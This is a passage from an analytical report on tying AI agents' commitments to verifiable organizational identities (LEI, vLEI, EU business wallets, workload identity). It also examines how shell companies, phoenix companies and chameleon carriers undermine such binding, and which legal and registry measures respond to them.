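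The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) comes closer. It is a unique 20-character code for organizations that take part in financial transactions, according to Biometric Update's *As automation scales, GLEIF positions vLEI as enabler of secure digital infrastructure*. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) accredits the bodies that issue the codes, and anyone can look up a holder's record.

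According to Biometric Update's *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust*, each code identifies one legally distinct organization, so Harrow and its subsidiary would have different codes. The records can still connect them, because holders report, with some exceptions, which parent companies include them in consolidated accounts. Two companies that one person owns privately have no such parent, so this reporting would not connect shell companies owned that way.

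GLEIF has also developed a verifiable LEI, or vLEI, a digital credential that combines an organization's LEI with a person's identity and official role. GLEIF's chief executive, Alexandre Kech, wants to extend this to agents. According to Biometric Update's *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, a counterparty could then check which organization an agent acts for, what the agent may do and for how long. Kech argues that managing delegated authority this way is more efficient than giving each agent its own identity. This would suit a commitment log, which could trace the promises of all Harrow's agents to one LEI. However, GLEIF is promoting its own system, and its paper on agents and payments is a discussion paper, not a report on a system in use.

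The network of vLEI issuers is growing. Biometric Update's *DirectTrust, GLEIF partner to advance verifiable organizational identity in healthcare* reports that GLEIF has approved TrustAsia, a certificate authority in Shanghai, and plans to let intermediaries approve issuers in American healthcare, though it is still writing the rules for this. Veridian is another new issuer, according to a headline on a December page by Pincovski (2026), *GLEIF qualifies Veridian as a vLEI Issuer for its wallet*.

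European business wallets would offer similar functions under EU law. In June 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would let companies use the wallets to prove their identity, sign documents and delegate legal authority to representatives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*. A document from the Council of the EU (2026) also mentions a common directory. How well the wallets could support a log depends on the final law.

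That law was still under negotiation in late 2026. MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* reports that EU lawmakers have approved a draft, and BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets*, an automated tracker, showed Parliament and Council in talks on 21 October. According to Biometric Update's *EU Council advances business wallet framework for corporate digital identity*, member states would have 24 months after the law took effect to accept the wallets for administrative procedures, and another year for complex functions.

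Payment networks register agents for a narrower purpose. Mastercard and Visa both announced programs in 2025 that help shops recognize approved agents, mainly those that buy things for cardholders. A network can quickly exclude an agent that cheats, but its records cover only payments through that network.

Workload identity comes from data centres, where companies need to know which running program is making a request. Under SPIFFE, a widely used standard, a service checks certain properties of the program before giving it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues explain that thousands of copies of one agent can each have their own certificate. Proposed "dual-identity" credentials would also cover the agent's owner, and would help a log if they included the owner's root identifier. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a September IETF draft, still a work in progress,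 on managing agents' identities.

NIST has so far published only guidance. Otsuka and colleagues list a concept paper with no implementation instructions and an initiative on agent standards that began in February 2026. NIST's ten principles from October don't create a register where a buyer could look up who launched an agent.

| Scheme | One root identifier | Agents covered | Affiliates grouped | Transfers and closures | Sanctions | Status in late 2026 |
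|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-validated certificate | No | Those using the domain | No | No | Authority can revoke it | In general use |
| Organization-validated certificate | No | Those using the certificate | No | Only through new checks | Names an organization to sue | In general use |
| LEI | Yes | None directly | Partly | Yes, if the record is current | Names an organization to sue | In use, mainly in finance |
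| Verifiable LEI | Yes, through the LEI | Those the organization authorizes | As for the LEI | As for the LEI | As for the LEI | In use; agents under discussion |
| European business wallet | Depends on final law | Depends on final law | Depends on final law | Depends on final law | Depends on final law | Under negotiation |
| Payment-network registration | At most within one network | Those using the network | Not its purpose | At most within one network | Network can exclude the agent | Early commercial programs |
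| Workload identity with owner credential | Only if the owner field contains one | Those on participating systems | No | Credentials expire quickly | Depends on the owner named | Workload identity in use; agent standard in draft |
| NIST's work | No | All, as a principle | No | No | No | Principles and plans |

No single scheme meets every requirement, but the schemes could work together. The LEI could be the root identifier, a vLEI could show that Harrow authorized an agent, and a workload certificate could show which program signed the promise. Kech similarly describes the vLEI as a layer above the identities of devices and agents.

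Agents outside such organizations would still have no obvious issuer for their credentials. The technical standards for these credentials are mature, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, but no widely trusted body issues them. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates free and automatic and became almost universal. Nobody has both the standing and the funding to do the same for agents.

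### Agents missing from the list

The requirement that every agent carry the root identifier is the hardest to check. If Harrow publishes a signed list of twelve agents bound to its LEI, anyone can verify that those twelve belong to Harrow, but a thirteenth agent might be selling Friday night under an unlisted key.

Zhao shows why better signatures can't solve this. The proof covers logs of an agent's actions, but the reasoning also applies to a list of agents. In Zhao's model, an organization writes and signs its own records. It may omit entries but never invents them, and it can't alter records that an independent party keeps.

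An auditor who reads only Harrow's published list of agents can't tell whether it is complete. Harrow might have twelve agents and list them all, or have thirteen and publish the same list. The auditor must reach the same verdict in both cases, and either "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong in one of them. An auditor who never wants to be wrong therefore has to answer "undecidable". Depositing a copy of the list with an outsider prevents Harrow from changing it later, but doesn't reveal an agent that was never on it.

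Zhao illustrates the difference between integrity and completeness with an invented company whose agent sends email. The agent's signed log passes every check and contains three messages with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The gateway's record shows that something is missing, but not who sent the fourth message, because a person could have used the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

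A bank could keep the second record for Harrow's sales, but no single bank can provide the independent record that Zhao's argument requires, one that would reveal any violation. An auditor would compare the payments into Harrow's account with its promises in the log, and a payment with no matching promise might reveal the thirteenth agent. But Harrow could have that agent's customers pay into an account at another bank. Some promises, such as a manufacturer's promise of exclusive supply, involve no immediate payment.

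No number of promises from listed agents can prove that the list is complete, but a single promise from an unlisted key can prove that it is incomplete if other evidence ties that key to Harrow.

Buyers may not need a complete list, as long as they all actually refuse promises without a root identifier. The thirteenth agent then can't sell anything, even if it exists. Buyers need Harrow's signature only to confirm that the agent they are dealing with belongs to Harrow, which a signature can do.

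### Can buyers enforce binding themselves?

Even if no law requires binding, buyers have some reason to insist on it. Chan and colleagues expect people to be more willing to deal with an agent if they can pursue its principal when something goes wrong, just as identity checks on drivers reassure passengers who book rides online. Platforms may also require binding to protect themselves. Chan and colleagues mention a man who used fake accounts to stream computer-generated music and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars.

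But a buyer may accept an unbound promise if it is cheap enough, and somebody else may bear part of the cost. Suppose a night on Harrow's machine is worth $11,000 to a second buyer. A bound seller charges $10,000 for an equivalent night, which leaves the buyer $1,000 better off. A seller using an unbound key offers a night for $7,000. The buyer thinks there is a 40% chance that this seller has already sold the night, and that a seller who had done so would choose at random which customer to serve.

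The second buyer then has an 80% chance of getting the machine, and its expected gain is

0.8 × $11,000 − $7,000 = $1,800.

The second buyer does $800 better by accepting the unbound promise. But an earlier buyer has a 20% chance of losing a night for which it paid $10,000, and the second buyer has no reason to consider that expected loss of $2,000.

If the earlier buyer always gets the machine, the second buyer's chance falls to 60%, its expected gain becomes an expected loss of $400, and it refuses. Harrow might serve the earlier buyer first anyway, since that buyer holds a bound promise and knows whom to sue. A law could ensure this by giving a bound promise in the log priority over an unbound one, much as some land registers favor a registered buyer over an unregistered one.

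A priority rule doesn't help with the data broker, because every fund gets a working copy. A fund that is offered an unbound copy at a discount may not care about exclusivity. Buyers' refusal therefore works best when they compete for one machine and worst when the seller can make another copy.

It is also hard for buyers to start refusing unbound sellers. While only a few sellers are bound, a buyer who insists on binding gives up most of the market, and sellers see little reason to pay for credentials that few buyers require. AI agents that shop for the lowest price could make this worse unless their instructions rule out unbound sellers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that voluntary identity schemes cover only those who choose to join. People who run agents on their own computers may have no one to issue them credentials, and a commercial platform has no incentive to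 vouch for agents it doesn't control.

Browser makers overcame a similar problem with certificate logs because a few of them could require logging on behalf of billions of users. A large marketplace for computing time could likewise require binding. However, a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may not want to turn sellers away, especially if buyers bear the losses.

A voluntary scheme also lets principals choose which agents to bind. He and colleagues describe a national identity system for agents in China. They say that binding is voluntary under current law and that a person who never links an agent to their identity isn't responsible for it. If courts took that view, Harrow could bind the agents that keep its promises and leave the thirteenth unbound. Under common-law agency rules, Harrow would still be responsible for a sale it had authorized, but the buyer would have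 to prove the agent's connection to Harrow.

Compulsory binding would remove that choice in law, but Zhao's argument about the two worlds would apply to a regulator that tried to enforce it by inspecting Harrow's list. It would be easier to regulate the parties that accept promises. Banks, for example, must check their customers' identities, so nobody has to compile a list of every person who might want an account. A law could similarly prohibit marketplaces and large companies from accepting exclusive promises above a certain value from unbound agents.

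Such a law works only where courts enforce it. He and colleagues predict that markets for agents' services will split between countries with strong legal protections and countries without them, because the first group shouldn't reveal a principal's identity at the second group's request without going through its own legal process. A buyer might then have a valid foreign identifier but no practical way to use it, and a deposit that the buyer's own courts can reach could be more useful than the seller's name.

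### What binding costs honest sellers

A public root identifier on every promise would let competitors follow Harrow's bookings and, if the promises named its customers, identify them too. Even a register without names can show which agents belong together. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users prove their identity privately, then record on a blockchain which agents are theirs. Anyone could look up these links, so a competitor that learned one agent worked for Harrow could find Harrow's other agents.

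The risks are greater for individuals who trade under their own names. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can threaten people's safety, discourage whistleblowing and make people less willing to express new ideas. They conclude that binding may not be appropriate for every use of agents. A log could limit the harm by requiring binding only for promises where a conflict would cause serious losses.

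Binding can also keep out small sellers. People acting in a personal capacity can't get an LEI, so the student who rents out a laptop for $5 a night wouldn't qualify. A small foreign company may have an LEI but also have registration papers that its buyers can't read. Kech, who has a product to offer smaller organizations, says that such barriers already shut them out of international trade. Sellers without an identifier could post deposits instead, but these tie up a lot of capital on larger deals.

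### Intermediaries that disclose only a match

Many of these costs come from publishing the identifier, and buyers don't need to see it to avoid a double sale. An intermediary could hold the identities and disclose only whether two promises clash:

1. Harrow registers its agents' keys with the intermediary, which checks Harrow's root identifier and keeps it confidential.
2. One of the agents enters a promise in the log under its own key.
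3. Before paying, the buyer asks the intermediary whether the same organization has made another promise that conflicts with this one.
4. The intermediary compares the promises under all of Harrow's keys and answers yes or no. It names Harrow only if a court orders it to.

When Harrow tries to sell Friday night again, the second buyer learns that the night is already promised and doesn't pay. The method would also catch the data broker if the log entries describe the dataset in the same way. Competitors could misuse the service by asking about one night after another to find out when Harrow was busy. The intermediary could prevent most of this by answering only people who hold a signed offer for the night they ask about.

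China's system shows how to divide the information so that the organization doing the comparison doesn't know any names. It was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. He and colleagues describe how it works for individuals:

- The Ministry of Public Security verifies the person and gives the State Information Center, a government agency, a reference number. The number is always the same for that person at that agency.
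- The State Information Center links the reference number to the keys of the person's agents, but doesn't learn the person's name.
- To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority must first get the reference number from the State Information Center and then the name from the ministry.

For companies, a state register of organizations takes the ministry's place. He and colleagues acknowledge that the State Information Center can link all of a person's agents into one profile, and treat this as a loss of privacy. The same linking would be useful for a commitment log, because the agency could compare promises made by one person's agents without knowing who that person was, though the paper doesn't propose this.

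It also says that the separation is institutional and that no mathematical barrier prevents misuse. Both agencies belong to one state, which can compel them to combine their records. The paper comes from people who work for organizations connected with the system, and it appeared before there were any results from real use. It suggests that such a design makes most sense when businesses threaten privacy more than the state does, and only where courts can restrain the authorities. The cryptographic tags described earlier avoid the problem, because readers can compare promises themselves without trusting anyone to hold the identities.

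A buyer also has to trust the intermediary when it reports "no match", because a signed answer, like Harrow's list of agents, can't prove that nothing is missing. Auditors could test the service by registering several keys for one test company, entering conflicting promises and checking the answers. If an intermediary missed 5% of conflicts at random, 60 such tests would have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. The tests would probably miss an intermediary that hid conflicts only for one favored client.

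Competition between intermediaries creates another gap. If Harrow registered half its agents with one intermediary and half with another, neither would find a conflict between the two halves. They could compare root identifiers, but hashing the identifiers first wouldn't hide them, because LEIs are public and anyone could hash the entire list and look for matches. The intermediaries would need a secret key for the comparison and an agreement to answer each other's queries promptly.

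### Dependence on registrars

An intermediary that keeps names secret still relies on somebody else to check them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It often didn't make the checks it claimed to, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A careless registrar of organizations could do similar damage by giving Harrow two root identifiers. A registrar that wrongly cancelled Harrow's only identifier could stop all of Harrow's agents from trading.

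Using several registrars limits the damage any one of them can do, but they must coordinate to keep identifiers unique. No current standard for agents prevents one operator from posing as many without placing all the trust in a single registrar, which *Toward Web 4.0* lists as an open problem. The problem is easier for organizations because governments already register them. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), one member state insisted that business wallets must not replace national business registers as the authoritative source.

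Buyers must also learn when a credential has been cancelled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a decentralized system has no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Current systems use short-lived credentials, which are awkward for agents that run for months. Harrow's agents might have to renew their credentials every day, and a buyer who prepaid for a night next month would have no assurance that Harrow would still exist by then.

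Even an accurate, up-to-date register assigns numbers to companies, not to the people who control them. The registrar can refuse to give Harrow Compute a second number, but will give one to any new company that Harrow's owner sets up.

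## When companies are as replaceable as keys

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own it. It can sign contracts, hold a bank account, own machines and be sued. A shell company has little beyond this legal identity, unlike a trading company, which also has staff and customers. In *Global Shell Games*, a report on how easily criminals can obtain shell companies, Findley, Nielson and Sharman point out that most of these companies serve lawful purposes, such as holding shares in other businesses.

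If a limited company can't pay its debts, its owners normally lose only the money they put into it, and creditors can't claim their other property. One person can own several such companies, each liable only for its own debts.

Suppose Harrow's owner sets up two more companies, Alder and Birch, and all three sell Friday night on Harrow's machine. Each company has its own registration number and its own list of agents, so a search of the log by root identifier finds three sellers with one promise each. The buyers who dealt with Alder and Birch can sue those companies, but by then they have paid the $20,000 to their owner and have nothing left.

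### The price of a company

Registering a British company online has cost £100 since 1 February 2026, according to the fee list of Companies House, the UK's company register. Closing one costs £13, and a company that is open for a year must also pay £50 to confirm its details. Opening and closing both Alder and Birch within a year would cost £226. At an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound, that is about $294, leaving the owner with $19,706 of the $20,000.

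Binding agents to companies therefore changes the deterrence condition very little. The most Harrow could lose by exposure was (V − V₀) + F, where V − V₀ is the difference in value between its present name and a new one, and F is the price of the new name. If every name must belong to a company, F becomes the price of a company. With V − V₀ at $5,000, replacing a $100 key with a $130 company raises this maximum loss from $5,100 to $5,130. The deposit a buyer needs from an unknown seller falls from $9,900 to $9,870.

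Starting over with a new company may also help a cheat less than starting over with a new key, because buyers can look up when a company was registered and avoid recent ones. But this would also hurt honest new companies, as any newcomer dues do. A cheat could get around the check by buying a "shelf company", one registered years ago and left unused so that it would look established.

The official fee leaves out other costs, such as an address and an accountant. Findley and colleagues put the usual cost of a shell company at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Even at $3,000 each, Alder and Birch would cost $6,000, and the fraud would still make $14,000. Price alone would prevent it only if each company cost at least $10,000, the amount each extra buyer pays. Britain raised its online fee from £12 to £50 in May 2024 and has since doubled it, as SME Web's *Companies House to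 double incorporation fee from £50 to £100* reports. The fee would have to rise more than seventyfold again to reach $10,000.

### Asking for an untraceable company

A company is most useful for hiding a double sale if nobody can trace its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. To prevent this, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tells countries to make sure the authorities can find out who owns a company. When Findley and colleagues did their research, this depended mainly on the firms that set up companies for clients, which were supposed to collect proof of identity.

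To find out whether they did, the researchers searched Google for such firms in every country. They found 3,773 firms in 182 countries, including 1,785 American ones. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails requesting a confidential company and asking what it would cost and which identity documents the firm required.

In the standard email, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another version, he advised on government procurement in a country known for corruption. In a third, he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treat as a warning sign in combination. Other versions cited the FATF's rule, mentioned penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute differences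 in the answers to the wording.

A reply counted as compliant if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo ID, such as a passport. Overall, 48% of replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no documents. The results below are percentages of all emails in the international part of the experiment. The remaining firms either refused or asked for weaker proof.

| Version of the email | No ID required | Certified ID required | No reply |
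|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Cites the rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Among firms that replied, 33% demanded certified identification from the customer who looked corrupt and 34% from the standard customer. Findley and colleagues stress that firms demanded it less often from the corrupt-looking customer, but most of that difference comes from firms that didn't reply. The more striking result may be that an obvious warning sign made firms no stricter. Offering extra money had a clearer effect, since only 28% of the firms that replied to that offer demanded certified identification.

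The researchers also calculated that, in the international sample, a customer would have to email 12 firms on average to get one offer of a company without showing identification. Harrow's owner could therefore expect to find both Alder and Birch with about 24 emails. To the researchers' surprise, it took only about 8 emails in rich countries, compared to 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In the separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified identification. Findley and colleagues conclude that rich countries were unwilling to enforce the rules, since poorer ones managed to do better.

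Some firms might have ignored the emails because they found them suspicious. To check, the researchers wrote to these firms again under another name, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90% ignored that email too, so suspicion probably wasn't why most of them didn't reply to the first.

The researchers never bought a company, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. The results are also old. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) dates the original experiment to 2011–12, before most of the reforms discussed below.

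Even perfect compliance would have solved only part of the problem for a commitment log. The firm that set up the company keeps the copy of the passport, and the police can ask for it after a crime. But a buyer who wants to know on Thursday whether Alder and Harrow have the same owner can't see it.

### Phoenix companies

Owners can also use companies for whitewashing. After selling Friday night three times under its own name, Harrow could transfer its machine to Alder for a token price and go into liquidation, still owing its buyers their money. Alder would then carry on the business with the same staff.

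Australians call this illegal phoenix activity. The Small Business Development Corporation's *Combating illegal phoenix activity* defines it as creating a new company to continue the business of one that its owners deliberately liquidated to avoid paying its debts. But starting again after a failure can be legal. Anderson (2019), in advice to the Australian Treasury, explains that people often use a new company to rescue a failing business. This becomes illegal when they intend to exploit the corporate form at the expense of unsecured creditors, such as employees and the tax office. Because the two cases differ mainly in intention, a register may show the same sequence of events for both.

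The practice is hidden, so estimates of its cost are rough. AICD, the Australian institute for company directors, cites a 2018 study by the accounting firm PwC that put the annual loss at A$2.85 billion to A$5.13 billion. According to Stacks Law Firm's *Company directors on a deadline to get their director ID number*, these losses include up to A$3 billion owed to suppliers and other trade creditors, A$1.6 billion in taxes and A$298 million owed to workers.

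Australia responded by requiring every company director to apply for a unique 15-digit identification number. Parliament passed the law in 2020, and it covers more than 2.5 million people. Failing to apply carries a civil penalty of up to A$1.1 million, according to iTnews' *Australian company directors now required to create digital ID*. ASBFEO (2022), the country's small-business ombudsman, expected the numbers to give regulators and advisers a fuller view of a director's history, including every company they had been part of. PwC's estimates predate the scheme, so they can't show whether it has reduced phoenix activity.

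If log entries included such numbers, a buyer could see before paying either company that Harrow and Alder had the same director. This would work both for a replacement company and for several companies that were selling the same night at the same time. A shared number would only be a reason to ask questions, since a professional director may serve a dozen unrelated companies. Different numbers would prove even less, because Harrow's owner could make a friend the director of Alder or pay a stranger with no assets to sign the forms.

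### Chameleon carriers

Some American trucking companies register as new businesses to escape their safety records. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gives each carrier a number, under which it records inspections, crashes and fines. A "chameleon carrier" abandons a number with a bad record and gets a new one.

GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, looked for new applicants whose details matched those of an older carrier with something to hide. It found 759 in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Some 18% of the matching applicants were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. This difference suggests that the method picks out dangerous companies, though a match doesn't prove that a carrier is a chameleon. At the time, FMCSA was checking for chameleons only among bus companies and household movers, which together made up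 2% of new applicants. It extended the checks to all applicants in February 2016.

The regulator adapted GAO's method for its own software. FMCSA's *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013) describes a prototype that compares each application with existing carriers and adds up points:

- 2 points each for the same Social Security number, employer tax number or number in a commercial business directory;
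- 1 point for the same phone number;
- 1 point if the company name and an officer's name both match;
- half a point for the same address.

In GAO's version, a score of 1.5 or more marks a possible chameleon. The software then checks the older carrier's record for a motive, such as a bankruptcy, a fine, a severe crash or an order to stop operating. If it finds both a match and a motive, it flags the application for an employee to investigate.

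If Alder applied with Harrow's phone number and address, it would score exactly 1.5. With a new phone number and no other change, it would score 0.5 and pass. The low weight for addresses makes sense, because firms that set up companies often let hundreds of clients use the firm's address. The method, like the monitors that look for links between keys, therefore catches careless owners better than careful ones.

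The motive test also assumes that the owner is trying to escape a bad record. When Harrow, Alder and Birch all sell Friday night for the first time, none of them has a bad record, so the software would find no motive. A commitment log could instead reveal clashing promises. Two companies with the same phone number are hardly suspicious for that reason alone, but they are worth questioning if both have promised the only machine they have for the same night.

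Vehicle records can link carriers that appear unrelated on paper. *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets*, an investigation by the trade publication FreightWaves, describes 32 carriers that together reported 38 vehicles to the regulator. Roadside inspectors had recorded 6,082 different vehicle identification numbers under those carriers, about 160 for each vehicle reported. They had inspected one pickup truck 15 times under seven carrier numbers. Leases and sales can explain why a truck changes carriers, but they hardly explain a fleet of that size. Buyers could link Harrow, Alder and Birch in the same way if the machine signed every promise with its own hardware key.

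GAO reported in 2009 that even after FMCSA had linked a new applicant to a banned company, it faced legal hurdles to stopping the applicant, such as proving that one company was the corporate successor of the other. The agency had to apply the law of each carrier's home state until it adopted a uniform federal rule in 2012. Under the rule's text, as reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance company, the agency can treat a carrier as a reincarnation of another if there is "substantial continuity" between the two businesses. It can treat carriers as affiliates if they share owners, managers or control, or if the same family runs them.

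If they did this to avoid the safety rules, the agency can order the new carrier off the road. It can also merge the two companies' records, so that the old company's history appears under the new number. Merging records could undo whitewashing in a log too, but somebody would need the authority to decide which companies to treat as one and to hear appeals.

In May 2026 FMCSA replaced a registration system that had asked for little more than an email address, a name and a physical address, according to MeriTalk's *DOT Unveils ‘Motus’ Truck Registration System*. In a notice published shortly before, FMCSA (2026) said applicants to the new system, Motus, would have to photograph an official identity document and scan their face. A contractor would check the company's officers and ownership structure. The agency also planned to verify about 800,000 existing registrants.

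These checks have caused trouble for honest companies. Benesch's *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026), a law firm's advice to carriers, reports problems linking old accounts to the new system and uploading proof of insurance. Some carriers had to assure customers that they were still authorized to operate, because the customers could no longer tell.

Nobody yet knows how many chameleon carriers there are. In July, the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026) announced a Senate bill that would require a study of the problem and a better way to detect such carriers when they register. Another bill would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate certain carrier numbers, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

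### Reaching the people behind a company

Several other measures could apply to whoever controls a company. Some can warn a buyer before payment, while others only help after a loss.

| Measure | Before the buyer pays | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Director numbers | Link companies with the same director, if buyers can search them | Show investigators the director's other companies |
| Public register of owners | Links companies with the same declared owner | Names someone to pursue |
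| Confidential register of owners | Lets only the authorities make the link | Helps the authorities trace the owner |
| Matching of registration details | Flags likely links for someone to check | Supports a decision to merge records |
| Successor liability | No link | Makes a new company pay the old one's debts |
| Disregard of the corporate form | No link | Makes the owner pay the company's debts |
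| Minimum capital | No link | Pays claims only if the company still has the money |
| Insurance or bond | Links companies only if the insurer investigates their owners | Pays valid claims up to a limit |

Britain has a public register of people with significant control over companies, which generally means those with more than 25% of the shares or votes. For years, people could be listed without having their identity checked. *Companies House doubles filing fee for incorporation* reports that identity verification became compulsory for new directors on 18 November 2025, with a year-long transition for existing ones. Verification also applies to people with significant control. If Harrow's owner truthfully declares control of all three companies, a buyer can find the connection for free. But someone else could still be giving the orders, because checking a passport only confirms that the declared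 owner exists.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. If Alder were a Delaware company, it wouldn't have to report its owner. The original law wouldn't have helped buyers much either, because the database was confidential.

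EU countries keep registers of company owners but restrict who can read them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened them to everyone, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, and set July 2026 as the deadline for member states to put this into national law. Journalists who investigate money laundering qualify, and so can people about to do business with a company who want to rule out a connection with money laundering. A buyer worried about a double sale might not fit that description, and an agent that needs a machine tonight can't wait long for a decision on its request.

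The cryptographic tags described earlier could show which companies in the log have the same owner without making the owner's name public. If every verified owner had a personal credential, each promise could carry the owner's tag as well as the company's identifier, and Harrow, Alder and Birch would share a tag for Friday night. The tag would also have to specify the machine. Otherwise, someone who owned two companies with one machine each would appear to have promised the same machine twice.

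Registers and tags both fail if the owner uses a front. They can also miss owners who split a company, since five partners with 20% each may all fall below the usual threshold of about 25%.

### Making somebody pay

If a link is discovered only after the fraud, courts may still make somebody else pay. A company that buys another's assets doesn't normally take on its debts. American courts make exceptions, known as successor liability, for instance when the new company is merely a continuation of the old one or when the transfer was meant to defraud creditors. Harrow's buyers could use successor liability against Alder if Alder took over the machine and the business. It wouldn't help if Alder had only sold one night and closed, because no other company would have taken over its business.

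Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the company's separate legal identity and holding its owner personally liable, but they do so reluctantly. American courts consider, among other things, whether the owner mixed company money with personal money or left the company without enough capital for its business. English courts generally require that the owner used a company to evade an existing legal duty. An owner who personally lied to the buyers may be liable for fraud regardless.

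In all these cases the buyers have to find the owner and prove the connection. Because their lawsuit may fail, the fraud can still be profitable on average unless the courts add a fine or a prison sentence.

A minimum capital requirement would make each company more expensive to set up. Germany requires €25,000 for its standard form of private company, while a British one can start with £1. But the company can spend that capital. Alder's owner could put in the €25,000, use it for computers or rent, and have none left when the buyers claimed their money.

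Compulsory insurance and bonds are closer to the deposits described earlier. American freight brokers must keep $75,000 available to pay claims. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* reports a rule, effective from January 2026, that suspends a broker whose security falls below that amount. Carriers lose their authority to operate if they can't show that they are insured.

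An insurer has its own reason to find out whether Alder is really Harrow, because it would have to pay if Alder cheated or failed again. But it can also be misled. One carrier in the FreightWaves investigation reported a single truck, and its premium depended on that figure, but inspectors recorded 675 vehicles under its number. Policies also usually exclude losses the insured causes deliberately, so buyers would need a bond that pays them even if the seller committed fraud.

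### The case for cheap incorporation

Companies that are cheap to register help far more people than they harm. ACCA's *Companies House Update* (2025), written for accountants, lists benefits of registering that include limited liability, easier credit, more ways to raise capital and greater credibility. Limited liability lets people try a business without risking their homes. The student who rents out a laptop for $5 a night might want that protection in case a fault destroys a customer's work.

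Separate companies can be useful to large businesses too. A firm that builds ten data centres may put each one in its own company, so that a bank can lend to one without examining the other nine. If the law automatically held every company in a group responsible for the others' promises, such loans would become riskier and more expensive.

A fee high enough to deter Harrow would fall mostly on honest founders. Suppose that one new company in 100 is set up to sell the same night twice, and that the government charges $10,000 for each registration. The 99 honest companies would together pay $990,000 to prevent a $10,000 fraud. The government could spend that money, but the fee would keep many of the honest companies from ever opening.

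It would be cheaper to leave incorporation as it is and require sellers making the most valuable exclusive promises to prove which company they are and who owns it. Deposits could again be the alternative. The largest promises might need both, because a front willing to sign for a company may cost much less than the $10,000 that each extra promise brings in.
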